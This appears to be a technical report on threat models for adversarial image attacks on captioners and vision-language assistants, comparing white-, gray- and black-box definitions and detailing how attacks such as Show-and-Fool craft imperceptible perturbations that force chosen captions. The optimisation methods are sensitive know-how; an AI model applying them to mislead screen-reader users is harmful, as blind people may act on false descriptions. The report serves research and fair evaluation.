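# Threat models for adversarial attacks on image captioning systems: what attackers are assumed to know, and how to compare attacks fairly

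## What is an image captioner, and what does a threat model for one specify?

An image captioner is a model that takes an image and outputs a sentence describing it. Screen readers, which read a computer's display aloud for blind people, use captioners to describe unlabelled pictures. An adversarial attack on a captioner changes an image, usually by an amount too small for a person to notice, so that the captioner outputs a wrong sentence or one the attacker chose. A threat model specifies what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do, and the difficulty of the attack depends on these assumptions. This report covers attacks that change the image when someone uses the captioner. It does not cover tampering with training data or getting an assistant past its safety rules.

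Wrong descriptions do harm even without an attacker. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, analysed a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that included 290 blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions. Of these, 51% used the descriptions at least once a day, and 21% said that a mistake had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One respondent asked for the directions on a tube of topical medication and was told "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Part of the gap may arise because blind users often cannot check the description against the picture. The survey concerned ordinary errors, but these users would have the same trouble catching an error planted by an attacker.

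### From picture to sentence

Most attack papers study captioners with two parts. The encoder turns the image into features, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture contains. The decoder turns those features into words, one after another. In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) took this design from machine translation, treating the image as the text to translate and the English description as its translation.

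At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words already written. The probability of a whole caption is the product of these step-by-step probabilities (the chain rule):

P(caption | image) = P(word 1 | image) × P(word 2 | image, word 1) × P(word 3 | image, words 1–2) × …

The last factor belongs to a special stop word that ends the sentence. Here is a photograph of a stop sign, with invented numbers:

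| Step | "a red sign", original image | "a brown bear", original image | "a brown bear", altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | a: 0.8 | a: 0.8 | a: 0.8 |
| Second word | red: 0.5 | brown: 0.002 | brown: 0.6 |
| Third word | sign: 0.9 | bear: 0.01 | bear: 0.9 |
| Stop word | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Whole caption | 0.27 | 0.000012 | 0.324 |

An attacker who wants the caption "a brown bear" has to alter the image so that the captioner's probabilities change from those in the middle column to those in the right-hand column. Papers usually use logarithms, which turn the product of these probabilities into a sum. The attacker can then try to lower a single number, the negative natural log-probability of "a brown bear", which is about 11.3 for the original image and 1.1 for the altered one.

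Each factor depends on the words before it. If the decoder chooses "brown" over "red" as the second word, it computes the rest of the caption given "brown", so changing one early word can change all the words after it. To get an exact caption, though, the attacker must make the decoder choose the intended word at every position.

The captioner needs a rule for turning these probabilities into a sentence. The simplest, greedy search, takes the most likely word at each step. Beam search keeps several of the best partial sentences at each step and picks one at the end. Vinyals and colleagues kept 20, and found that greedy search scored about 2 points lower on BLEU, which measures the overlap between a generated caption and human-written ones. A third option is to draw words at random according to their probabilities, so the same picture can yield different captions on different runs.

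Types of captioner differ mainly in how the features reach the decoder. In *Show and Tell*, the encoder is a convolutional neural network (CNN), then the standard tool for recognising objects, and the decoder is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one word to the next. The decoder receives the features only once, before the first word. Vinyals and colleagues got worse results when they fed the image in at every word, because the network fitted noise in the picture.

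*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) presented a working captioner that looks at the image again before each word. Its encoder keeps a separate feature vector for each region of the image. For each word, the model assigns the regions weights that sum to one and passes the decoder the weighted average of their vectors. The weights depend on the words generated so far, so a disturbance in one corner of the image may strongly affect one word and barely affect the next.

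Later captioners replaced both halves with transformers, the architecture behind current language models. ViT-GPT2 joins a vision transformer (ViT) to the language model GPT-2. Its decoder uses the image features to generate each word, through added layers called cross-attention. *Ask, Attend, Attack* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) names ViT-GPT2 and Show-Attend-and-Tell as the two most used image-to-text models on Hugging Face, the public model repository, and tests its attack on both. Mozilla used the same pairing for Firefox. Its *Experimenting with local alt text generation in Firefox Nightly* (2024) describes a 182-million-parameter model with a ViT encoder and a smaller version of GPT-2.

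In a newer design, a small network converts the image features into the format of word vectors and places them before the text, as if they were its opening words, so the model doesn't need cross-attention. The developer's blog post *All I Want for Christmas is a Better Alt Text* (2025) explains the switch to this design in a successor to that model. Training ran about five times faster and the captions were of comparable quality, but the new design lost some precision about where things are in the picture.

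Multimodal assistants, general-purpose chat models that accept pictures, now do much of the image description on phones. The Android Developers Blog (2024) described a version of TalkBack, Android's screen reader, that produced a first description with a model on the phone and could send the image to a larger model on a server for more detail. Robinson (2026) reports in *App's AI 'Eyes' for Blind Users Fall Short* that Be My AI, an app for blind users, starts every conversation with a full description of the photo and then takes questions. The output of such a system depends on the question as well as the picture and can be a paragraph long, whereas the early captioning attacks assumed a fixed task and one short sentence of output.

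### Adversarial images

An adversarial image, as Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, define it, is an image that someone has deliberately manipulated to make a model's prediction incorrect. The difference between it and the original is the perturbation. With x for the original image and δ for the perturbation, the attacker's problem in its general form is:

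choose δ to minimise loss(x + δ), subject to size(δ) ≤ ε, with every pixel of x + δ inside its valid range

The attack loss is any quantity that falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed.

The loss depends on whether the attack is targeted. A targeted attack must produce a caption, or particular words, that the attacker chose in advance, so its loss can be the negative log-probability of the chosen caption. An untargeted attack only has to make the caption wrong, so its loss can be the log-probability of the original caption, which the attacker minimizes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues published what they believed was the first work on adversarial examples for captioners, *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), which used targeted attacks. In one example, a picture of a red stop sign that looks unchanged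 to the eye gets a caption about a brown teddy bear on a bed. In a looser variant, the attacker chooses only keywords, and the captioner can build any sentence around them.

Chen and colleagues also wrote the problem slightly differently, with a penalty on distortion instead of a budget. They minimised c × loss + (size of δ)², where the constant c sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for success, and their program searched for a suitable c for each image. This affects how one reads the results. With a budget, the experimenter fixes the maximum distortion beforehand and reports how often the attack works, whereas with a penalty the distortion is itself a result and varies from image to image.

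Three measures of size recur in this literature:

- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes to pixel values.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The mean-per-pixel measure, which Zeng and colleagues use, is the average absolute change over all pixel values in all colour channels.

A budget of 0.1 or 15 therefore means little without the measure and the scale of the pixel values. Converting between the three measures also requires more information about the image.

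Threat models limit how much an attacker may change the picture mainly because the task is trivial otherwise. Anyone can get a caption about a teddy bear by submitting a photograph of a teddy bear, and the caption will be correct. The limit is meant to guarantee that the original description still fits the altered picture. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that budgets in these norms are a poor match for real threats, since a real attacker may have no reason to respect them. They still defend the practice, arguing that a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though passing the test proves much less.

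### Why a caption is not a label

Most of these ideas come from work on image classification, where a model assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. They apply only partly to captioning.

An image captioner has far more possible outputs than an image classifier. ImageNet, the usual classification benchmark, has 1,000 categories. Ten words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10^40 sequences, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the sensible ones still far outnumber any list of labels. A given captioner will not produce every sensible caption. Chen and colleagues point out that a model whose training captions contained no passive sentences cannot generate one, so they took their target captions from the model's own output on other images.

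Attacks on captioners are harder to measure because many different captions can be correct for the same image. For the stop-sign photograph, the captioner's top three suggestions included "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road" and "A stop sign on the corner of a street". An attack that swapped one for the other would have changed the output without misleading anyone. Someone therefore has to decide whether a new caption is wrong, and how wrong, unlike in classification, where any change to a correct label is an error by definition.

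Unlike most classifiers, a captioner divides clearly into two components, a visual encoder and a language model. Captioners often reuse a public encoder, so an attacker may have the encoder but not the language model. In *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks*, Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) assume an attacker who has the encoder and knows nothing about the language model. *I See Dead People* (2023) makes a similar assumption for a ViT encoder.

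An attacker with access to the encoder can still fail to control the caption. Chen and colleagues ran two standard classification attacks against the CNN inside Show-and-Tell. Both attacks changed the CNN's label to the chosen one every time, but when the full captioner processed the same images, only 34.5% of the captions for one attack and 22.4% for the other contained a word related to that label. Aafaq and colleagues explain convincingly that the decoder receives features from an earlier layer of the CNN, not its final label, so an attack aimed at the label targets the wrong layer.

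Chen and colleagues conclude that attacking a captioner is "strictly harder" than attacking a classifier. That seems right if the attacker wants one exact sentence. But an untargeted attack may well be easier on a captioner, because so many wrong captions would count as success.

### Goal, knowledge, access, limits

Carlini and colleagues build a threat model from the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible to test or trivially false. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates what attackers know from what they can alter, and criticises research that tends to treat both as simply present or absent. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also includes the computing effort an attack needs.

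For captioners it helps to divide capabilities in two, which makes four parts:

- Goal: what the caption must become, and whether any wrong caption will do.
- Knowledge: which parts of the captioner, and of any defence around it, the attacker has.
- Access: what the attacker can submit, and what comes back.
- Limits: how far the image may change, and how many queries and how much computing the attacker can spend.

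For example, someone might post a photograph of a flooded street on a web page without alt text, the written description that a page's author can attach to an image. A blind visitor opens the page in Chrome, using a screen reader with image descriptions turned on. According to Google's *Get image descriptions on Chrome*, the browser sends the image to Google's servers, and the visitor receives the description as speech or braille, without it appearing on the screen.

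Suppose the person posting the image wants the visitor to hear "a quiet street on a sunny day". This is a targeted attack because it aims for a particular description. A vandal who would accept any false description has an untargeted goal. The model runs on Google's servers, so an ordinary user posting an image has no access to its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its gradients (how the loss changes as each pixel changes).

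Google designed the feature so that a website cannot tell when a visitor is using it, so the poster never finds out what the visitor heard. But the poster can start a screen reader, open trial versions of the picture in the same browser and note each description. This access gives the poster text without word probabilities, and it is slow enough that a hundred attempts are plausible but a hundred thousand would take serious engineering.

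The poster owns the picture and may alter any pixel, but the changes are limited because sighted visitors to the same page must still see an unremarkable photograph of a flood. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers often leave a further assumption unstated, namely that the attacker directly controls the pixels the model receives. This assumption fails if the website shrinks or recompresses uploads.

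The threat model for the same photograph changes with the software that captions it. *Support image descriptions using local AI model* describes an offline captioner that the developers of NVDA, a screen reader for Windows, built around a publicly available ViT-GPT2 model. An attacker could download the same model, which is roughly 230 megabytes according to *NVDA 64-bit with on-device image description alpha build now available*, and compute exact gradients on their own computer without querying anyone else's system.

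That announcement stressed that the descriptions never leave the user's machine, which is good for privacy but also puts the whole captioner within an attacker's reach. The feature has so far appeared only in test builds. Christensen (2026), writing for NVDA's makers in *In-Process is out*, explained that testers had found the descriptions poor and inaccurate, and that the team had held the feature back from the 2026.1 release while it works on a better one. Firefox's captioner is similarly open, because Mozilla's model card for *distilvit* names the public encoder and decoder used to build it.

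So the person who posts a photograph might have full access to the captioner, or might only be able to query it and read the sentences it returns, depending on which program the visitor runs. A success rate measured in the first situation is little evidence of how well an attack would work in the second. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in physical systems, states the general rule that success rates have meaning only under a defined threat model and can't be compared directly across different ones. Papers on captioning use the labels white-box, gray-box and black-box for these differences, but they don't all define the labels in the same way.

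## Why do papers disagree about what white-box, gray-box and black-box mean?

Each label combines several assumptions, and authors use the same label for different combinations. The encoder and decoder often come from different developers, and the system around them may include private training data, a hidden prompt or a defence. An attacker with access to some of these but not others is usually called gray-box, so gray-box attackers can have little in common. The meanings of white-box and black-box also vary, depending on what an author counts as the whole system.

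### Definitions written for captioners

Zeng and colleagues give the most explicit definitions in the captioning literature:

- White-box: the attacker has the architecture, weights and gradients of both the encoder and the decoder, and the probability of each output word.
- Gray-box: the attacker has the architecture, weights and gradients of the encoder only.
- Black-box: the attacker has no internals and sees only what the captioner outputs.

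They then divide black-box attacks by what a query returns. With score access (which they call "score-based"), the attacker receives the probability of each word in the caption. With text-only access ("decision-based"), the attacker receives only the caption. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attacks on classifiers the same way in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A score-based attacker receives the model's confidence scores, and a decision-based attacker receives only the predicted label.

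In the stop-sign example, suppose a small change to the photograph raises the probability of "brown" as the second word from 0.002 to 0.05. An attacker with score access sees that the change helped and builds on it, while an attacker with text-only access still reads "a red sign" and can't tell that the change helped.

Zeng and colleagues' definition of gray-box leaves out queries, so they give the same label to *I See Dead People*, whose attacker never queries the captioner, and to an attack that queries its victim hundreds of times. Their definition of black-box also fits transfer attacks badly, since an attacker who works only on a surrogate model may not see any captions until the attack is finished. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision-language models, handles this better by dividing black-box attacks into query-based and surrogate-based.

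### Other meanings of gray-box

Even NIST's document, which was written to standardise the vocabulary, contains two definitions of a white-box attacker. In the first, the attacker knows the training data as well as the model, and one of NIST's examples of a gray-box attacker is someone who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Read literally, that would make most white-box attacks on captioners gray-box, because computing a gradient requires the weights but not the training images. The second definition appears in NIST's discussion of attacks that alter a model's input, where a white-box attacker needs to know only the architecture and parameters.

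*DAFAR* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes gray-box from white-box attackers by whether they know about the defence. DAFAR is an add-on for image classifiers that rebuilds each picture from the classifier's features and rejects the picture if the two versions differ too much. The gray-box attacker knows the classifier completely but is unaware of the add-on, while the white-box attacker knows both. The equivalent gray-box attacker on a captioner would have both the encoder and the decoder, which Zeng and colleagues count as white-box.

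Orhan and Lake (2019), in *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, studied a classifier with a memory. A network called the backbone turns a picture into features. The system compares these with a database of features from every training image, and the most similar ones count most towards the label. Their gray-box attacker knows the backbone but not the database. They argue that this is often more realistic than a white-box or black-box attacker, since developers usually take the backbone from a public source and keep the database private. They also note that gray-box has no clear meaning for the backbone by itself, presumably because the attacker can't know one part of the system and not another when there is only one part.

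*The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead requires less access for an attack to count as white-box. Its white-box attacker has access to the encoder and the projector, the small network between the encoder and the language model in newer captioners. Its gray-box attacker has access only to the encoder. Neither needs access to the language model, whereas Zeng and colleagues' white-box attacker does.

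Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, dropped the single middle category. They worked on the Hateful Memes task, in which a model decides whether a picture with text on it is hateful, and described five attackers:

1. One has the exact model, with its weights.
2. One has the training data and trains a similar model on it.
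3. One has the public component that extracts features from the image.
4. One has no part of the system but can compute attacks on public vision models.
5. One has neither access nor expertise and adds random noise.

This is much more informative than a label, but the numbering suggests a ranking that does not always hold. Neither the training data nor the feature extractor includes the other, and attacks using either one worked about equally well in the experiments, reversing roughly 45% of the predictions that had been correct.

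### Is the attack of Zhao and colleagues black-box?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) attacked captioners and multimodal assistants, and described its attacker as having only black-box access. Zeng and colleagues reclassified the attack as gray-box, reasoning that its surrogate is the victim's own image encoder.

The attack first alters the image until a surrogate encoder gives it features close to those of a picture of the target text. An optional second stage queries the victim and refines the result. The main surrogates were CLIP, a public model that gives matching pictures and captions similar features, and BLIP, a public captioner. CLIP comes in several sizes with separate weights. Zhao and colleagues name two of its image encoders, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, as examples of what an attacker might use. Other papers identify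 the encoders inside most of the victims:

- UniDiffuser uses CLIP ViT-B/32. *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024) therefore marks attacks on it from that surrogate as gray-box.
- LLaVA uses CLIP ViT-L/14, according to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026).
- BLIP is on both of Zhao and colleagues' lists, as a surrogate and as a victim.
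- BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use a larger encoder, ViT-g/14, which matches neither of the two named CLIP encoders.

So a shared encoder was possible for several victims, but Zhao and colleagues' main results table doesn't show which ones had it, because it lists the surrogates for all six victims together as encoders "such as CLIP". The first stage alone moved the captions far towards the target for BLIP and UniDiffuser but hardly at all for LLaVA. This may be because the surrogate matched the first two victims and not the third, though the models differ in other ways too. A match for BLIP-2 or MiniGPT-4 can't be ruled out either, because Zhao and colleagues also tried BLIP-2's encoder as a surrogate in a separate test.

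The argument for the black-box label is that the attacker got nothing from the victim's owner. Anyone can download CLIP, and Zhao and colleagues treated each victim as a service that takes an image and returns text. They also acknowledged that transfer depends heavily on how similar the surrogate and victim are. The argument for gray-box is that a gradient computed on an identical encoder is the victim's gradient, no matter where the attacker got the file. Zeng and colleagues support this with an experiment in which the attack lost nearly all its effect when CLIP's encoder replaced the victim's own.

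That experiment used ViT-GPT2 and Show-Attend-and-Tell, neither of which Zhao and colleagues attacked. It shows that the attack can depend on a matching encoder, but not that Zhao and colleagues had one each time. Whether an attack is gray-box or black-box depends on both the surrogate and the victim, but Zeng and colleagues gave the whole attack one label. By their own definition, the attack with ViT-B/32 as the surrogate is gray-box against UniDiffuser and black-box against MiniGPT-4. They present their method as the first black-box attack on image-to-text models, which holds only if every one of the earlier experiments was gray-box.

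Later papers still disagree about how to classify the attack by Zhao and colleagues. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists it under gray-box attacks but describes the attacker as having only black-box access. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) counts it as a black-box attack and runs it against commercial models, with ViT-B/32 as the surrogate. The black-box label seems fair there, since outsiders don't know which encoders those models contain.

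An attacker can also have the right encoder without knowing it. When *ADVEDM* (2025) moved from a gray-box setting to one where the attacker knows nothing about the victim, it computed its attack on four public encoders at once. If a closed model contained one of the four, the attacker would have the victim's gradients but couldn't confirm it.

### Eight assumptions in place of three labels

A paper can avoid these disputes by stating separately what its attacker has:

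- Encoder weights: the exact encoder, including any retraining by the developer, or only a relative of it.
- Decoder weights: the language model, and the projector if there is one.
- Training data: the images and captions from which the captioner learned.
- Preprocessing: what happens to the picture before the encoder receives it, such as resizing or compression.
- Word probabilities: whether the attacker can read them or sees only the caption.
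- Queries: how many images the attacker may submit to the victim before choosing the final one.
- Prompt: the text that accompanies the image, and whether the attacker knows or controls it.
- Defence: whether there is one, and whether the attacker knows how it works.

The table applies the list to the main attacks. Its last row also covers *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a more recent transfer attack on commercial models. "Direct" means that the attacker's image reaches the model without a website or service processing it first.

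| Attack | Encoder weights | Decoder weights | Training data | Preprocessing | Word probabilities | Queries | Prompt | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | yes | yes | no | direct | yes | unlimited, on own copy | no prompt | none |
| Aafaq and colleagues; *I See Dead People* | yes | no | no | direct | no | 0 | no prompt | none |
| Zhao and colleagues, first stage only | depends on victim | no | no | direct | no | 0 | not used | none |
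| Zhao and colleagues, both stages | depends on victim | no | no | direct | no | about 800 | known, fixed | none |
| Zeng and colleagues | no | no | no | direct | no | 40 per round of search | no prompt | none |
| *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*; *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | undisclosed | no | no | unknown | no | 0 | not used | unknown |

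The figure of 800 queries comes from Zhao and colleagues' settings of eight steps with 100 queries each. Zeng and colleagues keep a pool of 40 candidate images and need a caption for each new candidate, so their query total depends on the number of search rounds.

Surrogate models have no column because they give the attacker no access to the victim. Nearly every attacker uses some. Even Zeng and colleagues, who take only text from the captioner, use a public image classifier to decide where to alter the picture and CLIP's text encoder to measure how close a caption is to the target. The choice of surrogates can affect an attack's success considerably. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, adding two models from outside the CLIP family raised success against OpenAI's GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points. A paper should therefore name its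 surrogates.

### Why attackers do not form a single ranking

Call attacker A at least as strong as attacker B if A has at least as much as B under every assumption:

A ≥ B if Aᵢ ≥ Bᵢ for every assumption i

If this holds, and both attackers have the same goal and the same limits on the image, A can run any attack that B can, so A's best attack is at least as good as B's. An attacker who has the complete captioner and knows its preprocessing, prompt and defence can generate any caption and read any word probability locally, and so ranks above every attacker who has only part of this. Score access ranks above text-only access for the same number of queries.

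Other pairs of attackers can't be ranked, so the ordering is only partial. Suppose one attacker has the encoder but can't query the system, and another can query it but lacks the encoder. The first can use a single gradient computation to find how a feature-based loss responds to a change in each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture. But this attacker never sees a caption, so can't tell whether the decoder ignored the change or the service destroyed it by shrinking the picture. The second attacker sees the combined effect of every part of the system, but has to find a useful change to those values by trial and error.

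Neither encoder access nor query access is always the weaker position. An attacker choosing between them would probably prefer the encoder to ten queries, but would probably prefer a million queries if the service had retrained its encoder. Zeng and colleagues call the text-only setting more challenging than all the other categories because it gives the attacker less information. That is correct compared with score access and white-box attacks, but it doesn't follow for encoder-only attacks without queries, because those attackers can't see the captions that a text-only attacker can.

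The order also ranks attackers, not the particular attacks they run. Orhan and Lake's white-box attack mostly failed against one version of their classifier with a memory, but examples from the gray-box attack fooled the same version easily. They explain that this version's last step obscured the gradients the white-box attack relied on. An attacker with white-box knowledge could have run the gray-box attack instead. For the same reason, when a text-only attack beats an encoder-based one, as Zeng and colleagues report, the result compares two methods and doesn't show what the best encoder-based attack could do.

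### Which assumptions are realistic?

Large vision-language models also reuse public encoders. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes CLIP as a foundation for various such models, and OpenFlamingo has the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA. This reuse may be becoming less common, since *Grounding-Driven Attack* lists three newer models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL, that each have their own encoder.

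Reusing an encoder helps an attacker most if the developer leaves it unchanged. Evtimov and colleagues found both unchanged and retrained encoders among models for Hateful Memes. Some models took features from a public object detector that was too computationally demanding to retrain, so an attacker could download the same detector. Others retrained their image network with the rest of the system, so there was no public copy of the retrained version.

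*I See Dead People* attacks the captioner ViT-GPT2 using only its encoder. A real attacker would have no reason to accept this restriction, because anyone who can download the encoder can download the decoder too. The paper ignores the decoder to save computation, not because the decoder is unavailable. Its experiment is still useful as a stand-in for attacks on captioners with a private decoder.

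Attackers can often get the training data for research models because, as Evtimov and colleagues point out, developers publish such datasets for academic use. None of the attacks in the table relies on this data.

Unlike many researchers, Zhao and colleagues state their assumption about preprocessing. They feed their images directly into the models and save them as PNGs to avoid compression loss. Hosted services rarely document how they process uploads. Lapid and Sipper did not know whether Hugging Face had modified its hosted copy of ViT-GPT2, but their images produced the same captions there as on their own machine. That result is encouraging for an attacker, although a public demonstration of an unmodified research model is about the easiest hosted target.

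Access to word probabilities is a strong assumption when the captioner is inside a product, as in the flooded-street example. Assuming that the attacker sees only the caption text is the safer default unless a service is known to return scores.

A limit on queries is realistic, but its size varies widely. NIST reports that recent methods typically fool classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. A script with access to a programming interface could easily make the 800 or so queries in Zhao and colleagues' second stage. Someone who submits pictures by hand and listens to a screen reader, at one a minute, would need more than 13 hours for a single image. Services can also cap or block repeated uploads, so a paper should state how many queries its attack uses.

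A plain captioner takes no prompt, so the attacker has none to know. For an assistant, which does take one, Zhao and colleagues fixed the question as "what is the content of this image?" and barred the attacker from changing it. This setup is reasonable for the opening description in an app such as Be My AI, although the app's own wording is hidden. It fits less well once the user asks questions that the attacker can't foresee.

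Hosted models also complicate the labels, because the interface does not show who has the weights. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) notes that the access mode it lists for each model it tested describes how the experimenters reached the model, not whether its weights are public. An attack that reaches an open model through a paid service can therefore look black-box, even though an attacker could have downloaded the whole model. The same paper warns against treating results from one version of a model as measurements of another.

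Outsiders can't easily judge whether an attacker knows about a defence. Liu and colleagues consider their unaware attacker the usual case, because confidentiality and product packaging make it difficult to learn everything about a system. A designer who relies on that is depending on the defence staying secret.

There is little evidence on real attackers, and it comes from outside captioning. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake pages built to steal passwords. The researchers identified 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. They resembled the fifth attacker described by Evtimov and colleagues, who has no access and no expertise.

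This is a good reason to doubt that someone attacking a captioner will typically compute gradients. It is weaker evidence that nobody does, because the researchers looked only at cases the detector classified with low confidence. They would have missed an optimised image that it misclassified with high confidence.

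## What can an attacker do who knows the whole captioner?

An attacker with the whole captioner can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the probability of any caption, and repeat the calculation thousands of times on their own computer. In published tests, this has often been enough to make the captioner produce an exact sentence chosen by the attacker for a picture that looks unchanged. Later white-box attacks reuse much of the design of Show-and-Fool, a 2017 attack by Chen and colleagues.

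### How Show-and-Fool works

The attack minimises c × loss + ‖δ‖², the penalty form described earlier, where ‖δ‖ is the L2 norm of the perturbation. Every pixel value of x + δ must lie between −1 and 1. To choose c, the program starts at 1 and multiplies c by ten until the attack succeeds. It then tries values between those that worked and those that failed, for five rounds in all.

Ordinary optimisers don't respect limits such as "between −1 and 1", so Chen and colleagues change the variable. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and arctanh reverses it. They set y = arctanh(x) and search for a new quantity w, with

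x + δ = tanh(y + w)

Every possible w now gives a valid image. For a pixel value of 0.9, y is about 1.47. Setting w to 0.5 raises the pixel to 0.96, and setting w to 10 still leaves the pixel just below 1.

For an exact caption the simpler of two losses is the negative log-probability of the target:

loss = −Σ log P(target word t | image, target words 1 to t − 1)

At each position, the program gives the decoder the earlier words of the target caption, even if the decoder would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. In the stop-sign example, it lets the attacker raise the probability of "bear" after "a brown" while the captioner would still write "a red sign".

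The second loss uses logits, the raw scores that the decoder gives to all the words in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities:

loss = Σ max(−m, highest logit of any other word at position t − logit of target word t)

The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. With "red" at 0.5 and "brown" at 0.002, the second position contributes about 5.5 to the loss. The attack lowers this until "brown" leads by the margin m. In the main experiments m was 1, which makes "brown" about 2.7 times as probable as the next most probable word. Once "brown" has that lead, the position contributes a constant −1, and the optimiser reduces the terms for the other words.

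If each target word is the most probable next word given the target words before it, greedy search will output the target caption. Beam search compares whole sentences, so it could still output a different caption, but this is less likely when each target word is much more probable than the alternatives.

Chen and colleagues recommend the logit loss for testing captioners in general because the gradient of a probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1. But their other loss uses the logarithm of p, whose gradient is proportional to 1 − p, a factor that stays close to 1 when the target word is very unlikely. This weakens their argument, although rounding can still cause problems if a defence makes the probabilities extreme.

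### Asking only for keywords

An attacker who wants certain words anywhere in the caption doesn't know which position to work on. The keyword loss therefore computes the margin for each keyword at every position, keeps only the smallest, and adds these up:

loss = Σ over keywords j of [min over positions t of max(−m, highest other logit at t − logit of keyword j at t)]

There is also no target sentence for teacher forcing, so the program starts with the original caption as the decoder's input. Every five steps, it replaces this input with the captioner's current output.

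Two keywords can also compete for the same position. If "dog" is the top word at the second position and "cat" is a close second, both have a small loss there, but the caption can contain only one of them at that position. Chen and colleagues add a gate that replaces a keyword's margin with a very large number wherever another keyword is already the top word. The minimum for "cat" then has to come from another position. With the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", a picture of a cake got the caption "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

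Most of these terms require something that only the captioner's owner, or someone with a copy, can compute:

| Part of the attack | What it needs from the captioner |
|---|---|
| Distortion penalty and change of variable | Nothing except the range of pixel values |
| Log-probability loss | The probability of each target word after the target's earlier words, and its gradient |
| Logit loss | The logits of the whole vocabulary at each position, and their gradients |
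| Keyword loss | The same logits and gradients, and a new caption every five steps |
| Gate | The leading word at each position |

The gradient has two factors:

change in loss per pixel = change in loss per feature × change in features per pixel

The decoder's weights give the first factor and the encoder's weights give the second, so an attacker with only the encoder needs a substitute for the first. Score access may not be enough to compute the loss. For example, a service that outputs "a red sign" and the probabilities of those three words doesn't provide the probability of "bear" after "a brown".

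### What Show-and-Fool achieved

Chen and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell on 1,000 images from the validation set of MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Each target was the model's caption for another randomly chosen image. An exact-caption attack succeeded only if the output matched the target word for word, and a keyword attack only if the output contained all the keywords.

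| Target | Logit loss: success, mean L2 | Log-probability loss: success, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8%, 2.213 | 95.4%, 1.858 |
| One keyword | 97.1%, 1.589 | 99.2%, 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5%, 2.363 | 96.9%, 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0%, 2.626 | 95.7%, 2.120 |

The means cover successful attacks only. For the 299 by 299 pixel colour images that this encoder takes, an L2 norm of 2.213 corresponds to a typical change of about half a step on the usual 0–255 scale. That is far too small to see, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file might undo part of it through rounding, unless the attack allows for that. A thousand optimisation steps took about 38 seconds on one graphics card.

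The log-probability loss needed less distortion in every row, with similar success. This is a little surprising, since the logit loss no longer applies to words that already lead by a fixed margin. Perhaps that margin is larger than some positions need.

More surprisingly, three keywords took more distortion than a whole caption. An image that produces a full caption also produces every keyword in it, so the keywords can't be the harder target in principle. The cause is probably the search, because the keyword attack changes the decoder's input every five steps, which changes the function it is minimising.

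Many failed attacks still produced some of the keywords. With larger values of c, captions missing at least one of the three keywords contained about 1.5 of them on average. Chen and colleagues also found that some of their images misled other captioners.

### Fixing some words and leaving others open

*Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses partial captions as targets, which fix the words at some positions and leave gaps at others. This goal falls between a full caption and a set of keywords that can appear anywhere. For a picture of a double-decker bus, the target was "A bird is … over a … of water", and the captioner produced "A bird is sitting over a truck of water".

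The probability of a partial caption is a sum over every way of filling its gaps:

P(fixed words | image) = Σ over all fillings P(fixed words, filling | image)

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million ways to fill two gaps. Xu and colleagues treat the missing words as latent variables (unknown quantities) and give two ways to estimate them along with the perturbation.

Generalised expectation maximisation (GEM) alternates between two steps. It first holds the image fixed and estimates how probable each word is in each gap. It then holds those estimates fixed and changes the image to increase the average log-probability of the completed captions minus a distortion penalty, λ‖δ‖². GEM considers only the three most likely words for each gap, so two gaps give nine possible captions.

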